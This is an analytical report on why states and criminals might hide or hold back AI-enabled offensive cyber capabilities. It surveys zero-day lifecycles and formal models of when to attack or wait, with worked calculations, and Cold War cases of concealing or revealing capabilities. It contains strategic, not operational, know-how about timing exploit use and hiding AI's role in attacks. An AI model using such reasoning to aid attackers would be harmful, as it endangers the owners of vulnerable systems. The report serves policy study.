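# Why states and criminals may conceal offensive AI capability instead of using it

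## What it means to hold back an offensive capability

An offensive cyber capability is the means to break into a computer system against its owner's will and then spy on it, steal from it or damage it. States build such capabilities for espionage, sabotage and war, and criminals build them for money. Either may hold a capability back rather than use it. Defenders can learn from an attack how it worked and often fix the weakness it exploited, so the holder may do better by waiting for a target that is worth the loss. Similar reasoning applies to AI systems that find software flaws and write attack code. If the public record contains few attacks that show advanced AI at work, attackers may lack such AI, or they may have it and be concealing it.

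An actor holds back an offensive capability when it could attack now and would gain from doing so, but refrains because the attack would spoil a better chance later. Attackers often delay for other reasons. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) argues that the large fixed cost of developing an exploit leads attackers to put off building and deploying new ones. To outsiders, delaying to save money looks much like holding back. In this report, concealment means a choice by people and organisations, not an AI model hiding its abilities from the people who test it.

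### One flaw, from discovery to patch

Suppose a company sells software for logging in to an office network from home, and one of its programmers forgot to limit the length of a user name. The mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do what the system should not allow. It may go unnoticed for years. Whoever finds it first, whether a researcher, a criminal or an intelligence agency, still needs an exploit to turn it into a weapon. An exploit is working code or a method that takes advantage of the flaw. The finder usually also needs a payload, the code that copies the files or wipes the disks once the intruder is in.

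*Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* (Hall and Rowe, 2018) describes three options for someone who finds a software flaw. The finder can keep the flaw secret, either to attack with it or to sell it. The finder can tell the vendor privately, so that a fix comes before any publicity. Or the finder can publish the details without warning, which pressures the vendor to produce a fix. The last two options both count as disclosure. A stockpile is a set of vulnerabilities or exploits that a holder keeps secret for possible later use.

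These options differ in how easily the holder can change course. An agency that keeps the login flaw secret today can still disclose it next year, but once it tells the vendor, it cannot undo the disclosure. A seller may keep a copy of the exploit but cannot control how carefully the buyer uses it. Max Smeets, who studies military cyber forces, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal* that when several clients may own the same exploit, each has a reason to use it quickly, before another client's clumsy attack makes it worthless.

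An exploit can also stop working while its holder keeps it secret. A second party may find the same flaw independently, which is called rediscovery. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Ablon measures this with a collision rate, the percentage of vulnerabilities that others independently discover and disclose in a given period. The vendor may also remove the flaw without knowing about it, in a routine update that happens to rewrite the affected code. Lidestri and Rowe (2022), in *Quantifying the Milestones of Cyber Vulnerabilities*, call it obsolescence when an exploit loses its effect without being used. The holder cannot easily check that the exploit still works, because a realistic test may help the target discover it.

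If the holder attacks, the victim first has to notice, which takes minutes if the whole network goes down but may take much longer if the intruder only reads email. Analysts then have to work out which flaw let the intruder in, often by taking apart code designed to erase its tracks. The vendor has to write a patch and test that it breaks nothing else. Customers have to install it, and some will not. Lidestri and Rowe group these obstacles into an awareness delay, a patching delay and an adaptation delay. Until every customer has installed the patch, the attacker can keep choosing whether to stop or go on using the exploit against those still exposed.

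For this reason, Hall and Rowe object to equating "single-use" with "perishable". A single-use weapon is useless after the first attack, while a perishable one loses its value gradually, even if nobody uses it. The login exploit is perishable, and how fast it loses value after an attack depends on how noticeable the attack was and how many victims it had. Formal models reduce the holder's problem to two probabilities: persistence, the chance that an unused exploit will still work in the next period, and stealth, the chance that it will still work after use.

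CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the reporting of software flaws, describes a flaw's status more exactly. Its *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle* tracks whether each of six events has happened: the vendor knows of the flaw, a fix is ready, the fix is in place, the public knows of the flaw, an exploit is public, and someone has observed attacks. These events can happen in different orders. A company that runs the software on its own servers can install a fix as soon as it is ready, without announcing it, whereas customers who run their own copies normally have to hear about the fix first. But a fix cannot be ready before the vendor knows of the flaw, or installed before it is ready, so the six events allow 32 combinations.

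In 24 of those combinations the fix is not yet in place, and the flaw remains useful to an attacker. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Equities Process* places only two of the 24 within the United States government's equities process, its procedure for deciding whether to disclose a vulnerability or keep it secret. In those two, neither the vendor nor the public knows of the flaw and no exploit is public. They differ only in whether anyone has observed an attack. A flaw can therefore remain useful to attackers well after it is disclosed.

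Those two combinations correspond to one of several meanings of "zero-day". The American charter uses the term for an exploitable vulnerability that neither the vendor nor the public knows about. According to SC Media's *To disclose or not to disclose, RAND study weighs 0-day options*, the RAND study uses it for a flaw that has no publicly released fix. *Look What You Made Us Patch*, by Google's threat analysts Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), uses it for a flaw that attackers exploited before a public patch existed.

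If a researcher reports the login flaw to the vendor in March, criminals begin exploiting it in April, and the patch comes out in May, Google's analysts will record a zero-day, although under the American charter the flaw stopped being one in March. An exploit that an agency has kept secret and unused for years is a zero-day under the charter. Google's definition excludes all such held-back exploits because nobody has attacked with them.

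### Three things to hide

An actor with AI tools can conceal a particular exploit, the AI system that produces exploits, or AI's role in an attack. It can reveal one of these while still hiding the others.

The most familiar example of a capability held back is a software exploit, which outsiders almost never see directly while it is private. CERT/CC leaves the event "an exploit exists" out of its model because observers nearly always infer it afterwards, from a published exploit or an observed attack. Using an exploit can cause its holder to lose the capability, because defenders may detect the attack and patch the vulnerability.

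Patching the login flaw doesn't stop the system that found it from finding another, in the same product or a different one. Military planners already think about human-built exploits in roughly this way. In *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, Tierney, Wilson and colleagues estimate the cost of maintaining a minimum number of working weapons as individual ones expire. In effect, the programme pays for the ability to replace them. An AI system that finds flaws and builds exploits provides that ability faster and at lower cost.

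Using such a system may still reveal that it exists. If one group used working exploits for many unrelated products in a short time, defenders would start to wonder how it had got them. They could not patch the group's system, but they could search their own code with similar tools, install updates faster, or press AI companies to cut off suspicious accounts. An actor that expects such a response has a reason to hide the system even when it is willing to use the exploits.

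How well an actor can hide an offensive capability depends on whose computers run the model. A company that hosts a model can examine what its customers do with it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has studied attackers' techniques by looking at what they ask its models for. But anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately. Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, points out that users of such a model can look for zero-days and create exploits with no AI company monitoring them. An actor doesn't need a secret model either. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, used publicly available models to build its own system for finding and exploiting flaws, which it describes in *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*. It concludes that hostile states and criminal groups can build something similar, if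 they have not already, but it did not report catching anyone with such a system.

AI's role in an attack can stay hidden even after the attack is discovered. The login exploit works the same way whether a person or a model wrote it, and a victim who recovers a copy may be unable to tell from it which one did. An attacker can therefore lose an exploit to a patch, be named in the news, and still keep its AI system secret.

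### Four explanations for silence

Some AI attacks do become public. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public catalogue that Miessler introduced in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (2026), lists hundreds of reported attacks in which attackers used AI or were credibly suspected of using it. In most of them AI assisted a human attacker, and in far fewer it ran the attack on its own. According to the catalogue, its counts reflect only what somebody noticed and wrote up. Spectacular cases seem to be missing. A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, finds no game-changing AI-powered attacks by state-sponsored groups. Later sections test four possible explanations for such an absence.

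Attackers may not have the capability. The Lawfare commentary leans toward this explanation. It grants that AI makes attackers more efficient, especially weaker ones, but finds little evidence that it makes capable states' operations more effective, meaning more reliable at getting in, producing the intended result and avoiding detection. AI's performance in tests does not refute this, because real attackers work in messier environments and face live defenders, as *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* notes. On the other side, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports that AI is measurably changing the pace at which people discover and exploit flaws, though a general change of pace is weak evidence of what any one state can do.

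Attackers may have the capability but be holding it back. Smeets suggests in *A Matter of Time* that the short useful life of cyberweapons may help explain why states deploy them much less than espionage tools. If so, the same could be true of exploits that AI produces. Restraint is the hardest explanation to check, because an unused capability leaves no victims or traces.

A third possibility is that the attacks happen undetected. Charrier and colleagues give two reasons to take this seriously even without AI. Most routers, firewalls and similar devices at the edge of a network cannot run the monitoring software that would reveal an intruder, so the count of zero-days in them is probably too low. Attackers have also become better at hiding their activity, which may partly explain why Google's analysts see fewer attacks through web browsers. Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is making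 Chinese attacks in particular harder to detect and to punish.

Finally, defenders may detect an attack without recognising that it used AI. Whether they recognise it depends largely on the evidence the attacker leaves behind. *AI Hacking Incidents* grades a case as confirmed when, for instance, an investigator has recovered the prompts or found malware that calls on a language model. It gives a lower grade when a security firm has inferred the use of AI from the style of the code or its comments. The catalogue may therefore miss an AI attack if the attacker deletes the comments and runs a private model.

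These explanations can all be true at once, for different actors or even for one actor with several tools, but they lead to different expectations. If states are holding back AI-built exploits, some should appear in a serious crisis. If attacks are going undetected, investigators should find them later, when they go back over old logs. If defenders detect the attacks but not the use of AI, the attacks are already in the ordinary statistics, perhaps as more zero-days or faster exploitation. If attackers lack the capability, none of this should happen.

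### Why compare with zero-days

Evidence about hidden AI systems is thin, so most claims about them have to rest on comparison. Zero-days are the best comparison because their holders face a very similar choice, and because that choice is well documented. The United States has a published charter for deciding whether to keep a flaw or disclose it. Companies record which flaws attackers exploited before a patch, and researchers have measured how long exploits last. Even so, Ablon calls the publicly available research sparse. It is also biased, because an exploit normally enters the public record only after someone has used, leaked, sold or disclosed it, so researchers can't draw a representative sample that includes those still secret.

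The comparison is weakest on scarcity. A good exploit has been worth saving largely because it took an expert a long time to make. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that this shortage of skilled labour used to confine attackers to a few valuable targets or to crude attacks on everyone. They argue that AI agents remove this limit by letting attackers try thousands of targets and profit even if few attempts succeed. An attacker who can replace an exploit by next week loses little by using it up today. This argument is weaker for the most heavily defended targets, where even a strong system may only rarely find a working exploit.

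AI may also make it more likely that someone else will rediscover a secret flaw. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) relays a developer's report that AI agents could find a flaw from only a rough idea of what it was about, before the public patch was available. Holders of secret exploits have always faced the risk of rediscovery, but if a rumour is now enough for other people's agents to find the flaw, waiting becomes riskier and the case for using an exploit early gets stronger. There is still reason to hide the system that makes the exploits, though the history of zero-days offers much less guidance about that.

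The equities process assumes that a government agency has found the flaw and that officials will decide what to do with it. But some of the strongest systems for finding flaws belong to private companies, among them Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic chose not to release to the public. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) observes that when a company controls such a model, the question of who decides whether, when and to whom to disclose a flaw becomes fraught.

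## Formal models of when to attack and when to wait

The holder of a secret exploit can lose it by using it or by waiting too long. In *Timing of cyber conflict*, Axelrod and Iliev (2014) reduced this dilemma to one equation for one attacker with one exploit. The equation can be solved by hand, and its solution is the lowest stakes at which the attacker should use the exploit. Several later models extend or contradict theirs.

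### The equation

At the start of each period, say a year, the holder learns the stakes, s, which is how much an attack would be worth that year. The stakes might be very high during a war, moderate when a rival has a new technology worth stealing, and low otherwise. The holder knows how often each level comes up but not when. So the best plan is to pick a threshold, T, and attack in any year when the stakes are at least T.

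The other symbols are:

- Pr(s ≥ T), the chance that a given year's stakes reach the threshold, which is also the chance that the holder attacks that year
- G(T), the average stakes in the years when they do reach it
- P, persistence, the chance that the exploit still works next year if the holder does not use it now
- S, stealth, the chance that it still works next year if the holder does use it now
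- w, the discount factor, where 0.9 means that a gain next year counts for 90% of the same gain today
- V, the value of holding the exploit, counting everything it may still earn

In a year when the holder attacks, it earns G(T) on average and keeps an exploit that has a chance S of surviving, which is worth wSV today. In a year when it waits, it earns nothing and keeps an exploit worth wPV. Weighting the two by how often they happen gives

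V = Pr(s ≥ T) × [G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)] × wPV

V appears on both sides because an exploit that survives until next year is worth as much then as it is now. Collecting the V terms gives

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) ÷ [1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]

The best threshold is whichever T makes V largest. There is a shortcut, which Axelrod and Iliev do not write out but which follows from their equation. Attacking today earns s and leaves wSV, while waiting leaves wPV. So the holder should attack when

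s ≥ w(P − S)V

The right-hand side is the expected loss from using the exploit, which is the extra risk of losing it multiplied by its value. High persistence increases this loss in two ways, by widening the gap between P and S and by making the exploit more valuable. Low stealth also widens the gap. Rare large stakes raise V without increasing the gain from attacking in an ordinary year, so they also favour waiting.

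The best time to attack depends on how the stakes vary relative to one another, not on their general level. If every stake were ten times larger, both sides of the inequality would grow tenfold. If the stakes never changed, waiting would gain nothing, so the holder should attack at once and keep attacking. Axelrod and Iliev suggest that criminals who live off stolen credit cards are in this position.

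### Two worked examples

Suppose a die roll from 1 to 6 sets the stakes each year. Let w be 0.9, and suppose that using the exploit halves its chance of lasting the year, so S = P/2.

Take a durable exploit first, with P = 0.8 and S = 0.4. Then 1 − wP is 0.28 and w(P − S) is 0.36. With a threshold of 3, the holder attacks on four faces out of six, for an average gain of 4.5:

V = (4/6 × 4.5) ÷ (0.28 + 4/6 × 0.36) = 3 ÷ 0.52 = 5.77

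A threshold of 2 gives 3.33 ÷ 0.58 = 5.75, and a threshold of 4 gives 2.5 ÷ 0.46 = 5.43. The holder should attack on a 3 or better.

If persistence falls to 0.3, with S = 0.15, attacking every year gives 3.5 ÷ 0.865 = 4.05, and sitting out the years when the die shows 1 gives 3.33 ÷ 0.8425 = 3.96. The best threshold is therefore 1. Even a poor use of the exploit is better than saving it, because it would probably stop working by next year anyway.

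Axelrod and Iliev also propose a die with faces worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, because the biggest events in international affairs matter far more than typical ones. They don't report results for this die, so the figures below are calculated from their equation, again with w = 0.9 and S = P/2.

| Threshold | Chance of attack in a year | Average gain when attacking | V at P = 0.9 | V at P = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
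| 1 | 6/6 | 10.5 | 17.65 | 12.14 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 12.4 | 19.59 | **12.27** |
| 4 | 4/6 | 15.0 | 21.74 | 12.20 |
| 8 | 3/6 | 18.7 | 23.78 | 11.70 |
| 16 | 2/6 | 24.0 | **24.62** | 10.32 |
| 32 | 1/6 | 32.0 | 20.71 | 7.09 |

At P = 0.9 the best threshold is 16, where V = (2/6 × 24) ÷ (0.19 + 2/6 × 0.405) = 8 ÷ 0.325 = 24.62. At P = 0.3 it is 2, where V = (5/6 × 12.4) ÷ (0.73 + 5/6 × 0.135) = 10.33 ÷ 0.8425 = 12.27. The yearly chance of an attack rises from 1/3 to 5/6, even though the attacker has gained no capability and its exploit has become worse. Someone who only counted attacks could easily conclude that the attacker had grown stronger.

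The exact threshold of 2 deserves little weight, because at P = 0.3 the three lowest thresholds yield values that differ by only about 1%. The safer conclusion is that waiting is no longer worthwhile.

The rise in attacks is also temporary unless the attacker builds more exploits. If a state makes 25 exploits a year, with P = 0.9 and a threshold of 16, each exploit lasts four years on average, so the state holds about 100 and carries out about 33 attacks a year. If persistence suddenly drops to 0.3 and the state switches to a threshold of 2, it carries out about 83 attacks in the first year, as it uses up old stock, and 35 in the second. The rate then settles near 25, below the original 33, because most exploits now stop working soon after they are built.

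### Four cases

Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to four historical episodes. The best known is Stuxnet, a worm that disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Most observers attribute it to the United States and Israel. It relied on four zero-days, so a patch for any one of them might have stopped it from working. Even if each had a 90% chance of lasting the year, the chance of all four lasting was only 66%. Its designers took great care to hide it. The worm sped up centrifuges in short bursts while the control panel showed nothing unusual, and it went undetected for 17 months. Delaying Iran was also most valuable before it could build a bomb. In the model, low persistence, good stealth and high stakes all favour immediate use, and Stuxnet was apparently used immediately.

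The second case is the attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco, which Axelrod and Iliev attribute to Iran. It spread to 30,000 workstations, but the company quickly noticed and stopped it, and finished cleaning up within four days. The attack's poor stealth should have favoured waiting. Axelrod and Iliev explain Iran's haste by the high stakes, since Iran wanted to show audiences at home and abroad that it was not passive after Stuxnet.

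Everyday Chinese espionage against American companies, which China denies, uses up exploits even though the stakes are ordinary and discovery is common. Axelrod and Iliev offer two possible explanations. China may have expected its exploits to stop working soon anyway, or it may have expected good stealth against the many targets that are slow to notice intruders.

Their last case is about trade rather than computers. In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler, and China, which controlled 97% of world exports of rare earths, abruptly stopped selling them. Japan released the captain within three days. Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere so that China could not do the same again. China's control of the supply had very high persistence and very low stealth, so the model implies that China should have saved it for a more important dispute.

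This is weak evidence for the model. Axelrod and Iliev chose the values of persistence, stealth and stakes after they knew what had happened, and with three quantities to adjust, it is hard to find an attack that would not fit. In the Aramco case, they infer high stakes from the haste of the attack, then use those stakes to explain the haste. When the model's prediction failed in the rare earths case, they concluded that China had made a mistake. They may have been right, but if a failed prediction can be put down to a state's mistake, it is unclear what could count against the model.

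A further problem is that all four cases involve capabilities that somebody used. Testing a theory of waiting also requires cases in which somebody waited, and outsiders rarely see those. The equation is therefore best used to work out whether a change favors attacking or waiting, rather than to forecast when a particular state will attack.

### Adding losses

In *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, Paulson and Griffin argue that "stakes" is too vague to measure, since a polarised government treats every situation as high stakes. They also argue that each year's stakes should depend on the previous year's, whereas Axelrod and Iliev draw them independently. And they want to count the losses that follow discovery, such as the diplomatic damage when Germany learned of the alleged American bugging of Chancellor Merkel's phone.

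In their alternative the holder picks a date, τ, on which to deploy the exploit. The value of that choice is

V(τ) = P^τ × w^τ × G(τ) + Σ w^t × {E[G(t)] × S^(t−τ) + E[L(t)] × [1 − S^(t−τ)]}

where the sum runs over every period t after τ. G(t) is the gain in period t, L(t) is the loss (a negative number), and E marks an expected value. An undetected exploit keeps earning gains, and a detected one brings losses.

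Paulson and Griffin prove that if gains and losses stay constant or shrink steadily, the holder of an exploit should deploy it at once or never. Their formula oddly applies persistence only to the first period's gain, although an exploit that died before τ cannot earn anything later either. The rule still holds when persistence is applied throughout. With steady gains and losses, V(τ) is then (wP)^τ × V(0), so delay only shrinks the exploit's initial value. The holder should attack now if that value is positive and never use the exploit if it is negative.

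They also simulated 10,000 paths of ten steps each, in which gains changed at random at each step. When the changes were small, the best moment to deploy was usually the last step, and when they were large, it was usually near the beginning. But they picked the best moment for each path after seeing the whole path, which no attacker can do, so these results are a poor guide for planning an attack.

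Their treatment of the four cases has the same weakness as the original. They set Stuxnet's persistence at 0.2 and its stealth at 0.8, which would make the worm four times as likely to survive when used as when left unused, even though Axelrod and Iliev define stealth as the lower of the two.

Still, a state may leave an exploit unused for years because the losses from retaliation would exceed anything the attack could gain. From outside, this looks the same as saving the exploit for a better opportunity. But the state is not waiting for one, so a fall in the exploit's persistence would give it no reason to attack.

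### When the rival may hold the same flaw

Unlike the two previous models, the one Moore, Friedman and Procaccia present in *Would a ‘Cyber Warrior’ Protect Us?* includes an opponent who makes choices and lets the holder report the flaw and get it fixed. Two rival states run the same software. A state that finds a flaw can stockpile it or defend by telling the vendor, who in the model patches everyone's systems immediately. The finder does not know whether its rival already has the flaw.

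If either state discloses the flaw, both get a payoff of 0. If only one state holds the flaw in secret, it gets 1 − δ and its rival gets −1 − δ, where δ is the harm a state suffers at home from leaving the flaw open, for example to criminals. If both hold it in secret, each gets −δ. The first state finds the flaw before its rival with probability p, which measures its relative skill. In the basic game, the rival then rediscovers the flaw with probability 1 − p.

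Suppose the rival always stockpiles. Then stockpiling beats disclosure for the first state if

p²(1 − δ) > 2p(1 − p)δ

For evenly matched states, with p = 1/2, this reduces to δ < 1/3. Both states stockpile below that level, and one of them discloses above it. If their skills differ, the weaker state discloses. Both states disclosing is stable only in the extreme case of δ = 1, because a state that can count on its rival to disclose risks nothing by keeping its own finds secret. At worst, the rival has the flaw fixed.

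Moore and colleagues then treat the chance of rediscovery, r, as a separate parameter. Under their payoffs, evenly matched states will both stockpile as long as the domestic harm, δ, is below (1 − r) ÷ (1 + r). At a rediscovery rate of 0.1, which they thought realistic for ordinary software, states would tolerate domestic harm of up to 0.82 before one of them disclosed. At a rate of 0.8, the limit falls to 0.11.

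Rediscovery pushes a holder towards disclosure in this model, but towards attack in Axelrod and Iliev's. The two results are compatible because rediscovery makes a secret less worth keeping, and what the holder does instead depends on its options and on who gets hurt. A state whose own hospitals run the vulnerable software has much more reason to get it fixed than a criminal gang does.

In a second game, a state that finds a flaw either discloses it or prepares to attack with it, instead of stockpiling it. If both states prepare to attack with the same flaw, whoever strikes first wins. Evenly matched states both choose to attack. A state that expects to be quicker to strike always chooses to attack, however skilled its rival is. As in the first game, states prefer to defend in more cases when rediscovery is more common. Neither game includes retaliation, failed attacks, slow patching or third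 countries. Conditions also stay the same from year to year, so the games cannot show a state saving an exploit for a crisis.

### When to build exploits

*A Two-Period Game Theoretic Model of Zero-Day Attacks with Stockpiling* (Hausken and Welburn, 2020) examines whether an attacker should build exploits ahead of time. In the first period, the attacker divides a budget between exploits to use immediately and exploits to store. In the second period, it uses the stored exploits and can build more. A defender spends money on protection in both periods, and each side's success depends on its effort relative to the other's.

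The attacker stockpiles only if

cost of an exploit now ≤ w × cost of an exploit next period × a

where a is the appreciation factor, the value a stored exploit has next period relative to its value today. It is below 1 if the exploit goes stale and above 1 if events make it more useful. With w = 0.9 and a = 1, storing exploits makes sense only if the cost of making them will rise by at least 11%. If AI were about to halve the cost, a stored exploit would have to become more than twice as valuable to justify building it early. In the authors' baseline case, where costs and values stay the same, the attacker stores nothing.

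Stockpiling can greatly benefit an attacker when exploits cost less now than they will later. Once today's cost falls to about 63% of next period's, the attacker stores so many exploits that the defender gives up defending in the second period. An attacker who expects to lose access to a powerful model, or who expects software to become much harder to break, might be in this position. An attacker who expects better models every few months expects exploits to cost less later, and so has less reason to stockpile.

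### What AI changes

Writing about the growing trade in zero-days, Axelrod and Iliev argued that more searching for flaws would lead to more rediscovery, lower persistence, lower thresholds and earlier use. The argument applies equally if AI does the searching. In 2014 they put the persistence of browser exploits close to 1, because others had rediscovered only 3–5% of the flaws within three years. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, now warns that governments can almost never be sure that they alone have a capability, partly because rediscovery has increased.

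Persistence may fall more in some systems than in others. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, model hackers who choose which systems to examine. They prove that under realistic conditions attackers are more likely to find flaws first in closed systems than in open ones, because well-meaning researchers have less to gain from the extra effort that closed systems require. If so, a secret flaw in an obscure industrial controller may stay secret longer than one in a popular open-source library that thousands of people scan with AI.

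A low replacement cost probably matters even more. In the original equation, a lost exploit is gone for good. If the holder can replace it next year at a cost c, and c is less than V, the expected loss from using it drops from w(P − S)V to w(P − S)c. In the second example, the holder used the durable exploit, with P = 0.9, only when the stakes were 16 or 32. If a replacement costs 2, the expected loss is 0.405 × 2 = 0.81, and the holder should attack every year, even when the stakes are 1, although persistence is unchanged. This calculation assumes that the replacement is as good as the original and arrives in time, which is much more plausible for a common office product than for a well-defended military network.

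Two things push the other way, and the first is slow patching. When targets take months to install fixes, an exploit survives even after somebody else finds and reports the flaw, so persistence stays high and the holder loses less by waiting. But slow patching also lets an attacker keep using an exploit after its first victims discover it, which raises stealth. If persistence and stealth rise by the same amount, the holder should still be more patient, because the gap between them stays the same while the exploit becomes more valuable. Slow patching favours earlier use only if it raises stealth more than persistence, and by enough to outweigh the exploit's extra value.

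The second is a very uneven distribution of stakes. Suppose an attack is worth 1,000 in a war year, which comes one year in 50, and 1 in any other year. With P = 0.3 and S = 0.15, attacking every year gives V = 20.98 ÷ 0.865 = 24.3, while waiting for the war gives 20 ÷ 0.733 = 27.3. The holder should keep waiting, even though about 97% of its exploits will expire unused. So a fall in persistence need not prompt a state that cares only about a major war to attack sooner. The prediction that holders will use exploits rather than lose them is strongest for those with a steady supply of moderately valuable targets and weakest for military planners with one contingency in mind, unless they too can easily replace the exploits they lose.

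The same rule applies to the AI system that makes the exploits. Patches barely affect the system's chance of remaining useful, but it is worth far more than any single exploit, so the expected loss from using it could be large even if the risk of provoking wider defences is modest.

### Who gets the model first

All these models take each side's ability to find flaws as given. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) makes it depend on when and to whom an AI company releases a new model. The company can release it to everyone at once, withhold it from everyone, or give it to defenders first and to attackers some weeks later. Attackers and defenders then race over a small number of flaws in weekly rounds.

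The race is uneven because the defender has more to do. Both sides have to find the flaw, but then the attacker only has to build an exploit, while the defender has to write, test and ship a patch and wait about 63 days for everyone to install it. The attacker can also study the shipped patch to work out how to exploit the flaw on unpatched systems.

At each step a player succeeds with a probability that depends on its AI model. Nobody has measured these probabilities directly, so Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 estimate them from benchmark results while playing the roles of five security experts. For Claude Mythos Preview the estimates were 0.31 for finding a flaw, 0.26 for building an exploit, 0.31 for writing a patch and 0.37 for testing one. At these rates an attacker needs about 7 weeks on average to get a working exploit, and a defender needs about 10 to ship a patch. An attacker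 with only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, needs nearly 12 weeks, and the defender usually ships a patch first.

The gap in access between attackers and defenders therefore matters more than the level of capability they share. When both sides moved together from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks in the model rose from 0.27 to 0.34, and defenders ended up hardly better off. When defenders had Mythos Preview and attackers had Opus 4.6, the frequency fell to 0.26. The company's best policy in the model, given this benefit and the drawbacks of delay, is to give defenders a head start of 24 rounds, or about 168 days. Some head start was the best policy in 80–95% of the simulations run to allow for uncertainty in the estimates.

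The direction of this result is more believable than the number of days. The best head start is 24 rounds with two flaws and 12 with one, and it depends on a penalty for delay that the authors had to assume. The model also has only one AI company, so attackers cannot catch up by using a rival's product.

The simplification that matters most for concealed capability is the assumption that neither side knows of any flaw when the race begins. Real attackers may already hold exploits when defenders get the new model. Defenders' early access could then expose flaws the attackers have been saving, and Axelrod and Iliev's rule implies that some attackers should attack before the patches arrive.

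## When states reveal a secret capability

In the timing models, a holder gains from an exploit only by attacking with it. But a state can also gain from a weapon it never uses, if a rival knows about the weapon and becomes more cautious as a result. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, ask when a state should show a rival what they call a clandestine capability, meaning a weapon or intelligence method that depends on a weakness the enemy could repair if it knew about it. Unlike a new tank, an exploit may stop working once the enemy has read about it.

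A state with a secret capability can keep it hidden, claim to have it, or demonstrate it, and each option has a drawback. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) illustrates these options with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the country, but has not told anyone. The machine can't deter an attack because nobody knows about it. If a state only claims to have the capability, its rival will probably not believe it, just as an American general in the film dismisses the machine as a trick. If the state demonstrates the capability, it may show the rival what to fix.

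Secrecy can also be dangerous for states that would rather not fight. When both sides hide their best weapons, each may overestimate its chances of winning, which makes war more likely.

### Two conditions for revealing

Long explains the theory in *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), an International Security podcast episode. The decision depends largely on whether the capability is unique and how easily the rival can respond. A capability is unique in this sense if the holder has no other way of doing the same job, even if rivals could copy it. A state should be most willing to reveal a capability when it has substitutes and the rival would need years to repair the weakness it exploits, and should keep it secret when it has no substitute and the repair is quick. The cases in between depend on harder estimates, such as how long a repair would take.

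Green and Long's 2017 essay gives two extreme cases, one of concealment and one of disclosure. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed a programme called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to disrupt the Soviet command system, including its control of nuclear forces. The Americans kept it secret because it would have been extremely valuable in a war and fairly easy to counter. In 1983, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration published intercepted Soviet air defence communications to show that Moscow was lying about the incident. Disclosure was less risky in this case because the United States had other ways of listening, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their radio procedures.

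Long thinks revealing a secret capability is most useful in peacetime, when it can shape what a rival builds over many years. In a crisis, revealing it can make the rival back down, but the rival can then fix the weakness and return to the dispute two years later. In a major war, a state will use what it has.

### Hunting Soviet submarines

Green and Long's main evidence is the American effort to track Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles, which their earlier article, *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, describes. Early Soviet missiles had a short range, so the submarines had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to threaten the United States. The US Navy listened for them with a network of undersea microphones called SOSUS. At a certain depth, sound stays within a layer of water and travels very far with little loss, so the network could detect a submarine hundreds of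 miles away. It gave only a rough position, but that was enough to send a quiet American submarine to the area, where it might find the Soviet one and follow it for its entire patrol. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided with the vessels they were following at least three times.

In the 1960s the United States kept its ability to track Soviet submarines secret. American officials thought the tracking would warn them if Moscow was preparing for a major war, and they had few other sources of such a warning. They also thought the Soviets could counter the tracking fairly easily if they learned of it, which was another reason to conceal it.

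The Soviets still learned how well the Americans could follow their submarines, because John Walker, a US Navy communications expert, sold them naval messages from 1968 until his arrest in 1985. In the 1970s they introduced the Delta class, whose longer-range missiles could reach the United States from waters close to home, where the Soviet navy could protect the submarines. DOSITS's *The Cold War* reports that they also worked to make their submarines quieter. Long presents the move to home waters as a response to the lost secret. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, explains it more broadly, saying that Western tracking was improving and that longer-range missiles let the Soviets follow a preference for defence that they had always had. Some of the change might have happened without Walker.

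The US Navy then regained part of what it had lost. It towed sensitive sonar closer to Soviet home waters, picked up submarines as they left port and allegedly tapped Soviet undersea communication cables. In the 1980s its leaders became much more open about these abilities, including in testimony to Congress. Long attributes this openness to American confidence that the Soviets would struggle to build truly quiet submarines, however much they learned. A former American policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets that American military and industrial power was too great to match.

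The change from secrecy to publicity fits the theory, but it is only one case, and it does not show the effect of each condition separately. Long attributes the openness of the 1980s to the Soviets' difficulty in responding, not to any new American substitute. The Americans may have been overconfident about that difficulty, since DOSITS describes a decline in long-range detection by the end of the Cold War as Soviet submarines became quieter. Submarines have remained hard to find since. *Seeing Through 'Transparent Oceans'* (Sanchez 2026) finds that applying AI to sonar signals can improve detection, but only gradually.

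Soviet behaviour suggests that Moscow took seriously the threat that the US Navy would hunt submarines in Soviet home waters, although many civilian analysts in the West doubted that the Navy could do it. The Soviets may have believed the admirals' public statements partly because the Walker spy ring had already confirmed much of what they said.

### The risk of imitation

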